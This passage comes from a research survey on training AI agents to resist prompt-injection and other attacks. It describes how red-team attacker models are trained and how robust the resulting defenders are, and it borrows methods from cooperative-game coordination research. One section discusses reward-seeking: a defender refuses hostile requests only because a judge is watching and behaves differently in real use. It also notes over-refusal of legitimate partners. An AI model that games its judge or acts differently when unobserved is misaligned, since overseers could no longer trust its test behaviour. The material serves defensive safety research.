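| GFlowNet | 10.7% | 9.2% | 10.3% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

In cross-play between the last two methods, the full method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender trained on the plain GFlowNet's attacks. The plain GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a defender trained on the full method's attacks. Producing the extra variety took only 6% more computation.

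Yun and colleagues present this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but the two figures involve different attackers and different defenders, so their ratio doesn't measure how much safer either defender became. The 31.28% is more informative by itself because it shows that a defender can resist one attacker almost completely and still lose nearly a third of the time to another. Both attackers started from the same small Qwen model and earned rewards from the same classifier, so even this result tested the defender against a new training method, not a new model family. Some of the low figures in the table could also reflect over-refusal.

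*AgentSafeEvo* allows a cleaner test of the effect of a changing opponent, because Wang and colleagues also trained a defender against a fixed attacker, which kept writing new tasks throughout training but didn't learn from the results. They trained a third defender against a learning attacker but left out the full method's task weights, which give more influence to tasks that the defender handles inconsistently.

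| Test | Original model | Fixed attacker | Learning attacker | Learning attacker and task weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| MCP Security Bench, attack success | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 22.2% | 6.7% | Not reported | 6.2% |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.4 | 30.0 | Not reported | 6.5 |
| ALFWorld, tasks completed | 30.3% | 30.9% | 36.7% | 43.7% |

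On Agent-SafetyBench, the full method outperforms training against a fixed attacker by 13.2 points, and the attacker's learning accounts for 8.1 of them. That learning also helped with ordinary planning on ALFWorld. Developers can't assume that a learning attacker improves every kind of safety equally. Its advantage was largest on AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and nearly disappeared on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, where training against the fixed attacker had already provided most of the available protection.

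Wang and colleagues also checked for forgetting by pairing attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 100 held-out starting points. Later versions of both did better against every opponent, so new defenders were not losing their resistance to old attacks.

### Why a learning opponent may not be enough

Self-RedTeam's attacker used far more tactics when its opponent was learning than when it was fixed. But GPT-Red's predecessors collapsed against a single defender that was also learning. Two experiments by Chris Tava, a researcher at Microsoft, suggest that these results may be compatible, because a learning defender can delay the narrowing of an attacker's tactics without preventing it.

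Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker alongside a Phi-4-mini defender three times. An embedding model converted each attack into a list of numbers, so that attacks with similar meanings were close together. The measure of variety was

attack diversity retention = average distance between attacks on the same request now / the same average before training.

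A value of 1 means that the attacker is as varied as it was originally. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the three runs had values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while attack success had risen sharply. In two of the runs, variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66, so an early check would have been misleading.

The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compared a learning defender with a frozen one. After 12 attacker updates, the attacker had kept 0.89 of its variety against the learning defender and 0.50 against the frozen one. After 24, the figures were 0.55 and 0.52, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Halving the attacker's learning rate left more variety, 0.71, but made the attacker less successful.

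These effects are uncertain. Tava ran each version once, and the first two differed by 0.16 after two updates, when their settings were still identical. Each defender update was only about 12 steps, so a defender that learned faster might have kept the attacker more varied. Tava also didn't test the defenders on held-out attacks, so the experiments show how an attacker becomes less varied but not how much this harms the defender's ability to handle unfamiliar opponents.

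The attacker probably repeated itself because it earned a reward only for success. From the first update onward, its successful attacks were more alike than its attacks as a whole, and attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others. An attacker that learns only from success therefore has a steady incentive to repeat itself, even if its opponent changes.

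### When a stronger attacker trains a weaker defender

If an attacker's range of attacks narrows as it improves, the attacker that wins most often may not be the best one to train with. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compared two existing methods for training prompt-injection attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. The attacker from each method attacked a model on 560 tasks, and the researchers trained the model on the successful attacks, using either imitation of safe behaviour or reinforcement learning. They then tested the model on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, with three attack methods not used in training. The table shows results for the most successful of the three against each defender, and includes results for the researchers' own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

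| Defender | Training attacker | Training tasks where an attack succeeded | Worst attack success after reinforcement learning | Worst attack success after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.8% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 70.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.3% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
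| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE-Red | 41.1% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith was the stronger attacker on both models and supplied more training examples, yet its defender did worse than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. There were only 40 test tasks, so each is worth 2.5 points. Two of the three differences are only one or two tasks. The third is eight tasks, and if the results were independent, a gap of that size would appear by chance about 6% of the time between equally robust defenders. The experiment doesn't show that stronger attackers usually train weaker defenders. But PISmith succeeded on twice as many Qwen training tasks as RL-Hammer without a clear benefit to its defender, which suggests that attack success is not a good guide to training value.

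He and colleagues think that PISmith applied the same few strategies to more tasks. To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the defender, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They converted the descriptions into vectors and looked for a small dictionary of basic strategies that could be combined to reproduce them. If X holds the vectors, D the dictionary and Γ the amounts of each strategy, the calculation minimizes

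½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

The first term is small when the dictionary reproduces the descriptions accurately. The second is smaller when explanations use fewer strategies at a time. Another language model then rated how completely the dictionary explained attacks from an unseen method, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. If an attacker keeps finding useful new strategies, this score should rise as its collection grows. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two measurements.

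PIPETTE-Red earns an extra reward for a successful attack that the current dictionary explains poorly. The researchers rebuild the dictionary regularly and keep its old entries, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by reusing an old strategy. PIPETTE-Red's score reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama, and its defenders were the most robust in all four settings. It also collected the most attacks, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

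Some of the low attack rates came with worse performance on ordinary tasks. Training Llama to imitate safe behaviour on PISmith's attacks cut its success on ordinary tasks from 40.2% to 16.5%. Attacks may then fail partly because the agent seldom finishes any task. The complete PIPETTE method changes the defender's training as well. It rewards the defender for checking whether the user authorized each action, and gives it feedback on individual words instead of only the final outcome. With this method, Llama completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before training.

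This method's final tests are also a closer test of transfer between model families than GPT-5.6's. PIPETTE-Red starts as a copy of the model it attacks, so Llama trained against a Llama attacker, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B trained against a GPT-OSS attacker. In the final tests, both faced Qwen3.5-4B, which could revise each attack up to about 250 times. Under the stronger of two search methods, Qwen's success rate fell from 17.5% to 2.5% against Llama and from 92.5% to 10.0% against GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS still completed 82.5% of its tasks under attack, compared with 85.0% before.

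The result is encouraging because the attacker's family, its method and the tasks were all new. However, He and colleagues used a few of AgentDojo's simpler attacks to prepare their defenders, and a 4-billion-parameter attacker is weak by current standards. The ten percent rate also represents only four of 40 tasks, so the true rate could easily be twice as high.

### How variety can teach a defender to please its judge

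A wider pool makes it harder for the defender to rely on one attacker's habits. It should then learn a strategy that works against all of them, but more than one strategy may do so. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment. One such strategy is to work out what will earn a high reward and do that.

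To see roughly how this could happen, suppose a defender gets 1,000 updates, divided equally among its attackers. A trick that works against one attacker becomes 5% more common with each update involving that attacker, while a general strategy becomes 0.5% more common with every update. With ten attackers, each trick gets 100 updates and becomes about 130 times as common, and the general strategy becomes about 150 times as common. With 100 attackers, each trick gets ten updates and becomes only about 1.6 times as common, but the general strategy still becomes about 150 times as common. It can therefore become more common than the tricks even if it was much rarer at the start.

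Developers mostly want safety training to produce general strategies, such as "follow instructions only from people with the authority to give them." But "do whatever the judge will approve of" is also a general strategy if the same judge scores every encounter, and adding attackers does nothing to distinguish the two.

The second strategy can look safe. In a December 2026 post on LessWrong, Meinke, a co-author of the framework, distinguishes reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what will earn a high reward, from reward-hacking, where it earns a high reward by unintended means. A model could decide not to cheat on a programming test only because a grader would probably notice. Similarly, a defender might refuse a hostile partner's request because it expects a judge to read the conversation. This defender would pass tests with held-out partners as long as the situation looked like a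 test, but it might behave differently in a real negotiation.

A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. For a single update, it can take the form

change in a trait's average level = Cov(w, z),

where z is how strongly a reply shows the trait and w is the reply's probability after the update divided by its probability before. In a small simulated model, traits that went along with rewarded actions became more common, and traits that went along with poorly rewarded actions became rarer. A trait that no action displayed didn't change. If a defender's safest replies also tend to be suspicious of strangers, suspicion could spread in the same way.

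The support for the prediction about varied training is still mostly theoretical. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis but is also a simplification. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught checkpoints from different stages of a model's training what its grader wanted and what someone else wanted, and found that later checkpoints sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and found no effect. Neither experiment trained defenders against pools of attackers, but the prediction may still be right, which is another reason to use more than one judge.

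### Choosing a pool and noticing when it is too narrow

None of these experiments varies only the number of attackers, so they don't show how large the pool should be. A developer can instead test a candidate attacker against a defender trained on the current pool. If the candidate seldom succeeds, adding it would probably help little. By this test, adding the full *Active Attacks* attacker to a pool containing only the plain GFlowNet would be very useful, since it succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender trained on that pool. Adding the plain GFlowNet to a pool containing only the full *Active Attacks* attacker would be nearly pointless.

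An attacker used in training can't also serve as an unseen opponent in the final test, so a developer with attackers from four families may do better to train with three and save the fourth for the test. The pool should also include harmless encounters. Wang and colleagues used 6,000 hostile and 6,000 harmless starting points. But practice with many attackers doesn't teach a defender how to cooperate with honest strangers. Researchers have studied that skill more thoroughly in cooperative games.

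It is worth keeping old opponents, at least as stored attacks. Successful attacks take up almost no storage, and mixing them into later training helps keep the defender from forgetting how to resist them. A saved copy of the attacker takes more compute to run, but it can adapt to the new defender. Later defenders in *AgentSafeEvo* still resisted earlier attackers, but this may not always happen, so developers should test each new defender against the old attackers and return those attackers to training if their success rate rises.

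Sampling weights determine which opponents and tasks have the most influence. Favouring the attacker that wins most often seems natural, but a task on which the defender always fails provides no successful attempt to learn from, and a task on which it always succeeds provides no failure. Wang and colleagues therefore base the weight on how much the defender's score varies between attempts at the same task. If σ is the standard deviation of those scores, the weight is

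w = 1 + λ (σ − average σ) / (largest distance of any σ from the average).

Suppose there are two tasks and λ is 0.5. On one, the defender scores 2, 2, −2 and −2, so σ is 2. On the other, it scores −2 every time, so σ is 0. The average σ is 1, and the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. *AgentSafeEvo* applies the same weights to the attacker's learning and the defender's. Applying them only to the attacker's learning reduced attack success on Agent-SafetyBench further, from 17.8% to 14.1%. But it also reduced ALFWorld performance from 43.7% to 29.1%, so a developer who looked only at attack success would have chosen the less capable agent.

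A narrow pool can be hard to notice from the text of the attacks. By the end of Tava's run with a learning defender, 83% to 88% of training attacks began with the same four words, and more than half of the test attacks used hypothetical framing, up from 5%. Yet a standard measure of variation in wording had hardly changed, because the rest of each attack still varied. RL-Hammer's attacker likewise earned rewards for varied wording by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text, as He and colleagues note.

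Besides counting tactics, developers should check whether newly collected attacks help explain attacks from outside the pool. If attack success keeps rising during training but this coverage has stopped improving, more rounds with the same opponents will mostly repeat what the defender has already seen. Adding a new attacker or rewarding new strategies is then likely a better use of the remaining compute.

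## Borrowing methods from zero-shot coordination

Researchers who train agents for cooperative games have developed four kinds of method for dealing with partners with unfamiliar habits. They shuffle arbitrary labels during training, have agents practise with partners of different skill, reward practice partners for differing from one another, or stop agents from inferring hidden meanings from each other's choices.

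The experiments behind these methods trained small neural networks to play games. None trained a language model as the cooperating agent or measured safety. The suggestions for applying these methods to a defender are therefore untested inferences.

### Shuffling arbitrary labels

Other-Play, the method behind the bot that did well with people in Hanabi, uses a game's symmetries. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the game's situations, observations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi is a symmetry, but swapping the ranks 1 and 5 isn't, because players must play the cards in order. Hanabi's five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways.

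Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximizes

the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a randomly chosen symmetry and φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy with its labels changed to match. In practice, the training program draws a separate relabelling for each player at the start of every game, then translates everything that player sees and does. One player's red may be the other's green, so a convention such as "a red hint means discard your first card" fails during training and the players don't learn it. The relabellings have to be independent. If both players had the same one, they would still agree on which colour was red, and the convention would survive.

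When Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to their standard self-play method, the agents' average score with copies of themselves barely changed, but their average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding the side task of predicting which cards were playable raised it to 22.07.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if one player uses Other-Play, the other can't do better than to use it too. The proof applies when players can agree on a learning algorithm "but not on labels for actions and observations" (*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2021).

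Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on the labels it shuffles. One of the Hanabi agents learned to use a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled. Such conventions can sharply lower scores with a partner that doesn't share them. In the *Off-Belief Learning* experiments, Other-Play agents consistently learned to hint at a card's rank when they wanted their partner to play it. They averaged 22.81 points with an agent from one of their own training runs, but only 4.05 with an agent that had learned to use colour hints for the same purpose.

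In the manufacturer's case, the suppliers' names, their ID numbers and the order in which the scaffold lists them are plausible symmetries. If "Supplier A" is usually the attacker in training, the defender may learn to distrust the name. In every episode, the scaffold could rename the agents separately for each model and translate the names in their messages to match. It could also vary the wrapper around a message, such as JSON or plain text, as long as every wrapper carries the same information.

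Exchanging the role labels "user" and "tool" is not a symmetry because it changes the correct response. A user's instructions have authority, while a tool's output doesn't. A developer could instead vary how the labels are written while keeping each sender's authority the same. A simple check for symmetry is whether the judge should give the same reply the same score before and after the change.

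Shuffling can't do much about conventions in ordinary wording, because words aren't interchangeable. A defender and a partner that train together could come to use "as discussed" as a signal to skip a check, and relabelling the agents wouldn't prevent this. But language models from different developers have learned from much of the same human text, so they start with many conventions in common and may coordinate with strangers more easily than Hanabi agents do. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude such shared context from their problem.

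### Practising with partners of different skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 Overcooked agents by self-play, each with a different random seed. They saved each agent before training, when it had reached half of its final score, and at the end of training, which gave them 96 partners. Then they froze the partners and trained a new agent to score as highly as possible with partners drawn at random.

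Agents trained from different seeds learn different conventions, and the saved versions of each agent differ in skill. Saving these versions requires almost no extra resources, because the agents pass through these stages anyway. Freezing the partners forces the new agent to adapt to them, whereas agents that all learn together tend to become alike.

Strouse and colleagues tested which kind of variety mattered by leaving out the earlier versions, varying the partners' network designs, or doing both. The table shows the average number of soups delivered with three kinds of held-out partner.

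| Training partners | Imitation of human players | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages of training | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Three stages, four network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents only, four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Adding earlier versions of the partners to the training pool more than doubled deliveries when the Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) agent was paired with an agent that imitated human players. Varying the partners' network design helped when all of them were fully trained, but not when the pool already included different levels of skill. The designs differed only in width and whether they had memory, so this is weak evidence about differences as large as those between Qwen and Llama. The untrained agents used as test partners were also less novel than the other test partners,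 since the full pool contained similar agents. In a study with 114 people, FCP agents scored significantly higher than self-play agents and agents trained with an imitation of human players.

Very small models might make better clumsy partners than early checkpoints of a language model, because the model is usually a competent assistant before safety training begins. Very small models lose track of orders, repeat questions and send malformed offers even when they are not attacking, and a defender trained only with skilled honest partners might mistake these errors for signs of an attack.

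The compute required is manageable for small models. Training 32 partners, each with as much compute as Self-RedTeam's 7B defender, would take half the computing time allowed for one AdvGame run. But training 32 Qwen partners with different seeds would not provide partners from other model families.

### Rewarding the pool for variety

Separate training runs can also settle on the same convention by chance. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained five groups of four self-play agents on a game in which two players score by meeting at any one of four equally good landmarks. The groups covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, and in one group all four agents chose the same landmark.

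The researchers attribute this to a collapse in variety, but the average is about what chance predicts. Four agents that each pick one of four landmarks at random will cover 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴), or about 2.7, of them on average. With 32 agents, the probability that at least one landmark is missed is less than 0.1%. So a developer who can use only a few partners has more reason to reward them for being different.

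Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, do this by giving agents a bonus for actions that are rare in the population. If n agents have strategies π₁ to πₙ, the average probability of action a in situation s is

π̄(a | s) = [π₁(a | s) + … + πₙ(a | s)] / n,

and an agent that takes this action receives R − α log π̄(a | s), where R is its ordinary reward and α sets the size of the bonus. An action that the population takes 5% of the time earns a bonus of 3.0α, compared with 0.05α for one that it takes 95% of the time. Each agent plays with a copy of itself, so it still has to be able to cooperate with someone.

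The bonus raises the entropy of the population's average behaviour, which can happen either because the agents differ from one another or because each one acts randomly. Suppose two agents can each go left or right. If both always go left, the entropy is 0. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, it is log 2, or 0.69, the same as if both flip a coin every time. The bonus can therefore produce erratic partners instead of partners with different conventions. In the recordings that Zhao and colleagues describe, some agents were unpredictable, and one put an onion down in a random spot.

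TrajeDi, from Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compares sequences of actions instead of single ones. It trains the population together with a common partner B and maximizes

[J(B, π₁) + J(π₁, π₁)] + … + [J(B, πₙ) + J(πₙ, πₙ)] + J(B, B) + α × diversity.

The diversity term is high when it is easy to tell from a record of a game which agent played it. A setting between 0 and 1 controls whether the comparison is between individual actions or whole games. Without it, agents could earn the full bonus through trivial differences, such as one changed action in a long sequence.

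In a small test game, one player chooses a row and the other a column. Eight of the columns give a full score with only one row each, while the first column gives a full score with either of two rows. TrajeDi rewards the members of a population for differing from one another, but also requires each of them to work well with a common partner. They can do both perfectly only by choosing different rows that each give a full score with the first column. The common partners from 50 TrajeDi runs all coordinated with one another. Common partners trained without the diversity reward did only slightly better than chance when paired with one another.

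In a longer study with the same title, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) applied the method to Hanabi agents trained with Other-Play. These agents already averaged 23.65 points in cross-play. Training a common partner with a pool of them gave 23.66, and adding the diversity term gave 24.09. The pool noticeably improved scores only when its members were trained to differ, though the maximum score of 25 left little room for improvement.

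A third approach adds agents that score badly with the existing pool. An agent could do this by deliberately failing whenever it notices an unfamiliar partner. CoMeDi, the method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore starts some games by pairing the new agent with one from the pool, then lets the new agent take over both roles partway through and rewards it for finishing well. A developer who rewarded honest suppliers' agents for being hard to work with would need a similar safeguard, because some of those agents might otherwise learn sabotage.

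All these measures would need changes for language models, whose individual actions are tokens. A bonus for rare tokens would mostly reward odd wording, and comparing whole conversations would have much the same problem. Rewarding differences in strategy, as PIPETTE does for attackers, would probably work better. For honest partners, the relevant differences might be in how they negotiate, what they ask for and how they report a problem.

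### Relying only on what a message proves

*Off-Belief Learning* takes a different approach and tries to remove the need for conventions. Its agents choose each action as if a fixed strategy π₀ had produced everything so far and a new strategy π₁ will produce everything from now on. Training finds π₁, which chooses action a with a probability proportional to

exp[Q(a | h) / T],

where h is what the player has observed, Q is the expected score under those two assumptions, and T is a small number that makes the best action by far the most likely.

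Suppose π₀ acts at random. If a partner says a card is green, the player learns the card's color but can't infer anything from the partner's choice to mention it. The player still gives useful hints because it expects sensible play in the future.

Separate training runs should all find the same π₁ if players take turns and the game has a limited length. The last player's best action depends only on what it believes about the hidden cards, and π₀ determines those beliefs. Once that action is settled, the action before it has a definite value too, and so on back to the start. The argument fails for games in which players act simultaneously, such as the lever game, where the method is the same as self-play.

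In a small example game, Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Self-play agents learned to use the light, but about half used it to mean "cat" and half to mean "dog", so with unfamiliar partners they gained 10 points about half of the time and lost 10 otherwise. Off-Belief agents removed the barrier and earned 5 points with every partner.

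Developers can also repeat the process with π₁ as the new π₀. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, so it can assume that partners make reasonable choices. The table shows average Hanabi scores at several levels.

| Method | Copies of itself | Other runs | Agent that uses colour hints | Imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
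| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Because a level 1 agent ignores what its partner's choices imply, it scores about 3 points lower with copies of itself, but it does much better than Other-Play with the two unfamiliar partners. By level 4 the loss has almost disappeared. The advantage isn't universal, since level 4 agents averaged only 14.46 with the agent that used rank hints.

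Under the level 1 rule, a defender would treat a supplier's statement that "your manager has approved this" as proof only that the supplier sent those words. The defender would check the approval record, which is slower but works with every supplier, just as Alice can pay to remove the barrier whichever Bob she is paired with.

The theory requires only that π₀ ignore private information, so π₀ need not choose its words at random. Random text would be useless here because it is gibberish, and training on it would not teach the defender how to interpret real sentences. A developer could approximate π₀ with training conversations in which suppliers make realistic claims equally often whether or not the claims are true. The defender would then gain nothing by trusting an unverified claim.

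Hostile partners are a more serious obstacle. Off-Belief Learning assumes that all agents will cooperate from now on, and leaves competitive games to future work. A defender that doubted a supplier's past claims but expected its future actions to be helpful would still be vulnerable to hostile actions later.

### Does a more varied pool produce a better partner?

The strongest recent evidence that it does comes from *PopGen* (October 2026). Gemini 3 Flash writes many descriptions of possible behaviour, such as a cook who only puts onions in pots, and selects the best ones. It then turns each description into a short program that plays the game. A second call to Flash checks recordings to see whether the program behaves as described, and Gemini 3 Pro suggests corrections. Teiletche and colleagues trained a small neural network with the finished programs as its partners.

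The researchers tested the network in four games, each with four held-out partners that they wrote by hand and didn't show to the language models. The table compares PopGen's scores with the best result from four other ways of building a pool. The worst-case score is the lowest score with any held-out partner, averaged over five runs.

| Game | PopGen, average | Best alternative, average | PopGen, worst case | Best alternative, worst case |
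|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at a landmark | 1.70 | 1.56 (CoMeDi) | 1.41 | 1.40 (CoMeDi) |
| Gathering food | 0.87 | 0.81 (self-play pool) | 0.76 | 0.73 (FCP) |
| Hunting prey | 1.59 | 1.30 (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.33 | 1.07 (FCP) |
| Overcooked | 120.9 | 86.3 (CoMeDi) | 31.2 | 11.2 (CoMeDi) |

PopGen came first in every column, but some of the differences are small or uncertain. Its worst-case score in Overcooked has a standard deviation of 44.6, larger than the score itself. CoMeDi also did far better with the two Overcooked partners that only served soup, scoring 141 and 112, while PopGen scored 53 with each.

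In Overcooked, PopGen's agents scored 212 with their training partners and 121 with held-out ones, a loss of 43%. CoMeDi's agents fell from 313 to 86, a loss of 72%. A developer who looked only at the training scores would have picked CoMeDi, even though PopGen did better with held-out partners.

Teiletche and colleagues then varied the number of different partners in Overcooked from one to eight, while keeping the amount of training constant. With one or two partners, every trained agent failed completely with at least one held-out partner. With three or more, the worst-case score rose to as much as 39. The fourth partner improved the average score by 34%, and further partners added little. This threshold of four probably doesn't apply generally, because the Overcooked kitchen has only a few jobs to divide. There are far more tactics for attacking a language model, so safety training may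 need many more partners before the gains level off.

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a March 2026 study in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a collection of workshop papers. They compared five training pools across six Overcooked kitchens. In one pool, HSP, each agent has random likes and dislikes for particular sub-tasks. Another pool came from a new "quality diversity" search for the best team at each combination of the numbers of onions picked up, dishes picked up and ingredients put in the pot.

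| Pool | Spread of sub-tasks | Variation in skill | Loss when the partner changes | Score with held-out partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| FCP | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Quality diversity | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The quality-diversity pool had the widest spread of sub-tasks and produced the worst partner by a large margin. Across all five pools, the rank correlation between this spread and the final score was −0.4, but without the quality-diversity pool it was +0.2. The case against diversity therefore depends heavily on one pool, though that pool is enough to show that a high diversity score doesn't guarantee good coordination.

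PopGen measured the average distance between written descriptions of the partners, converted into lists of numbers, while Hedayatian and colleagues counted what the partners did. A cook who fetches three onions and one who fetches nine are far apart when actions are counted, though both may need the same help. A cook who only fetches onions and one who only serves soup need different help, and their descriptions would reflect this.

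The quality-diversity pool also had much less variation in skill, which FCP's results suggest is important. All of its agents started from a single trained agent, and the search changed only the last layer of the network. They may have shared habits that the counts didn't capture, as fine-tuned copies of one language model do.

The choice of test partners probably mattered too. Hedayatian and colleagues used test partners trained with random rewards for sub-tasks, nearly the same method that HSP had already used. Teiletche and colleagues used hand-written programs with clear roles, which resemble PopGen's partners. Each test may have favoured the pool made in a similar way to its test partners.

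A better measure would compare the responses that partners require. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, provide one. They train agents in pairs and define the similarity of pairs A and B as

s(A, B) = [J(A, B) + J(B, A)] / [J(A, A) + J(B, B)],

where J(A, B) is the score when the first player from A plays with the second player from B. If members of the two pairs can replace each other without loss, s is 1 and the second pair adds little to the pool. If the mixed pairs always fail, s is 0. For language models, a developer could let honest agents from different vendors complete orders with one another and keep those that have the most trouble with agents already in the pool.

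Ni and colleagues use this measure to group similar partners, train a specialist for each group, and pick a specialist by predicting what a new partner intends to do. In a difficult Overcooked kitchen, they increased the training pool from 5 partners to 75 and tested with 25 held-out agents. Their method kept improving as the pool grew, and so did a single agent trained with the whole pool, though it improved less. The single agent tended to settle on behavior that worked tolerably with everyone instead of adapting to each partner. So if performance plateaus as partners are added, the agent may be unable to use the extra variety they provide.

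Hedayatian and colleagues tested for adaptation directly by replacing the partner halfway through a game. An agent that has adapted to its first partner should do worse after the change. The size of this drop had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the score on held-out partners. With only five pools, a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time, so the test is promising but not yet reliable.

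### Hostile and honest partners in one pool

Zhao and colleagues also change how often the trained agent meets each partner. They rank the partners from easiest to hardest and choose each with a probability proportional to its rank raised to the power β. With four partners and β = 1, the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. As β increases, training concentrates on the hardest partner, so the agent comes closer to maximizing its lowest score across the partners. Zhao and colleagues prove that this guarantees a minimum score with any new partner that behaves similarly enough to one in the pool.

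Preparing for the worst possible partner makes sense with attackers, because a real attacker will use whatever works best. It makes less sense with honest partners, unless the developer first removes those that no agent could work with. In the lever game, a player who prepares for the least helpful possible partner has to choose almost evenly among the levers, and can count on only about 0.1 points. The developer should therefore check that each honest partner can complete the task with at least one other agent before adding it to the pool.

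A training pool of only attackers can teach the defender that unfamiliar partners are dangerous. Suppose attackers send 90% of the unusually formatted messages in training but only 2% in deployment. Refusing all such messages is right 90% of the time in training, but for every 1,000 in deployment, it stops 20 attacks and turns away 980 legitimate messages. A pool of only honest partners has the opposite problem, because the defender can do well by believing everyone.

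Ranking attackers and honest partners together could also leave the defender with little honest practice just as it is learning to refuse, because attackers will occupy the top ranks if their attacks succeed often at first. It would be safer to fix each group's share and rank partners within the group. Attackers would be ranked by how often they succeed, and honest partners by how often the defender refuses their legitimate requests or fails to finish the job with them. Both groups should include the same range of model families, formats and skill levels, so that the defender can't use these traits to tell who is hostile.

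Adapting to a partner also carries a risk that the cooperative games don't test. A defender that learns to trust a supplier after several honest exchanges may keep trusting it if someone takes over the supplier's agent. Developers could modify the partner-swap test by replacing an honest partner with an attacker partway through a conversation. In the kitchen game, a large loss after the swap is a sign of good adaptation, but here it would mean that the defender had transferred its trust in the honest partner to the attacker.

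## Training messages written by one model family

Training with a pool of live partners takes a lot of compute, because each step needs replies from several other models. Many developers instead train on messages that a language model wrote in advance, and one family usually writes all of them. Using one provider and one set of prompts is simplest, and some families refuse to write attacks more often than others. Self-RedTeam's Llama attacker refused about a quarter of the time and its Qwen attackers almost never did, so a developer who needs thousands of attacks has a reason to get them all from Qwen. Collections of model replies often come from a single model too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *More is Less* that one model wrote most of the replies in Anthropic's harmlessness data and another wrote those in BeaverTails, a second safety dataset.

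Suppose Qwen wrote every hostile message in a defender's training data. The defender could learn to recognize Qwen's wording, its usual tactics, or the harm a message is meant to cause, such as a payment to the wrong account. Recognizing the harm would help against a Gemini attacker. Recognizing Qwen's tactics would help only if Gemini used them too, and recognizing Qwen's wording probably wouldn't help at all.

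Models also differ in the harmful content they write. *HarmProfile* (2026) compared harmful material from 23 models and found that similarities between the models reflected their training as well as their capability. When models chose their own topics, few new ones appeared after about 3,000 items. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced valid material on all 100 topics the researchers named, so a developer will get wider coverage by supplying a list of harmful goals than by asking a model for more attacks.

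### How recognizable a family's writing is

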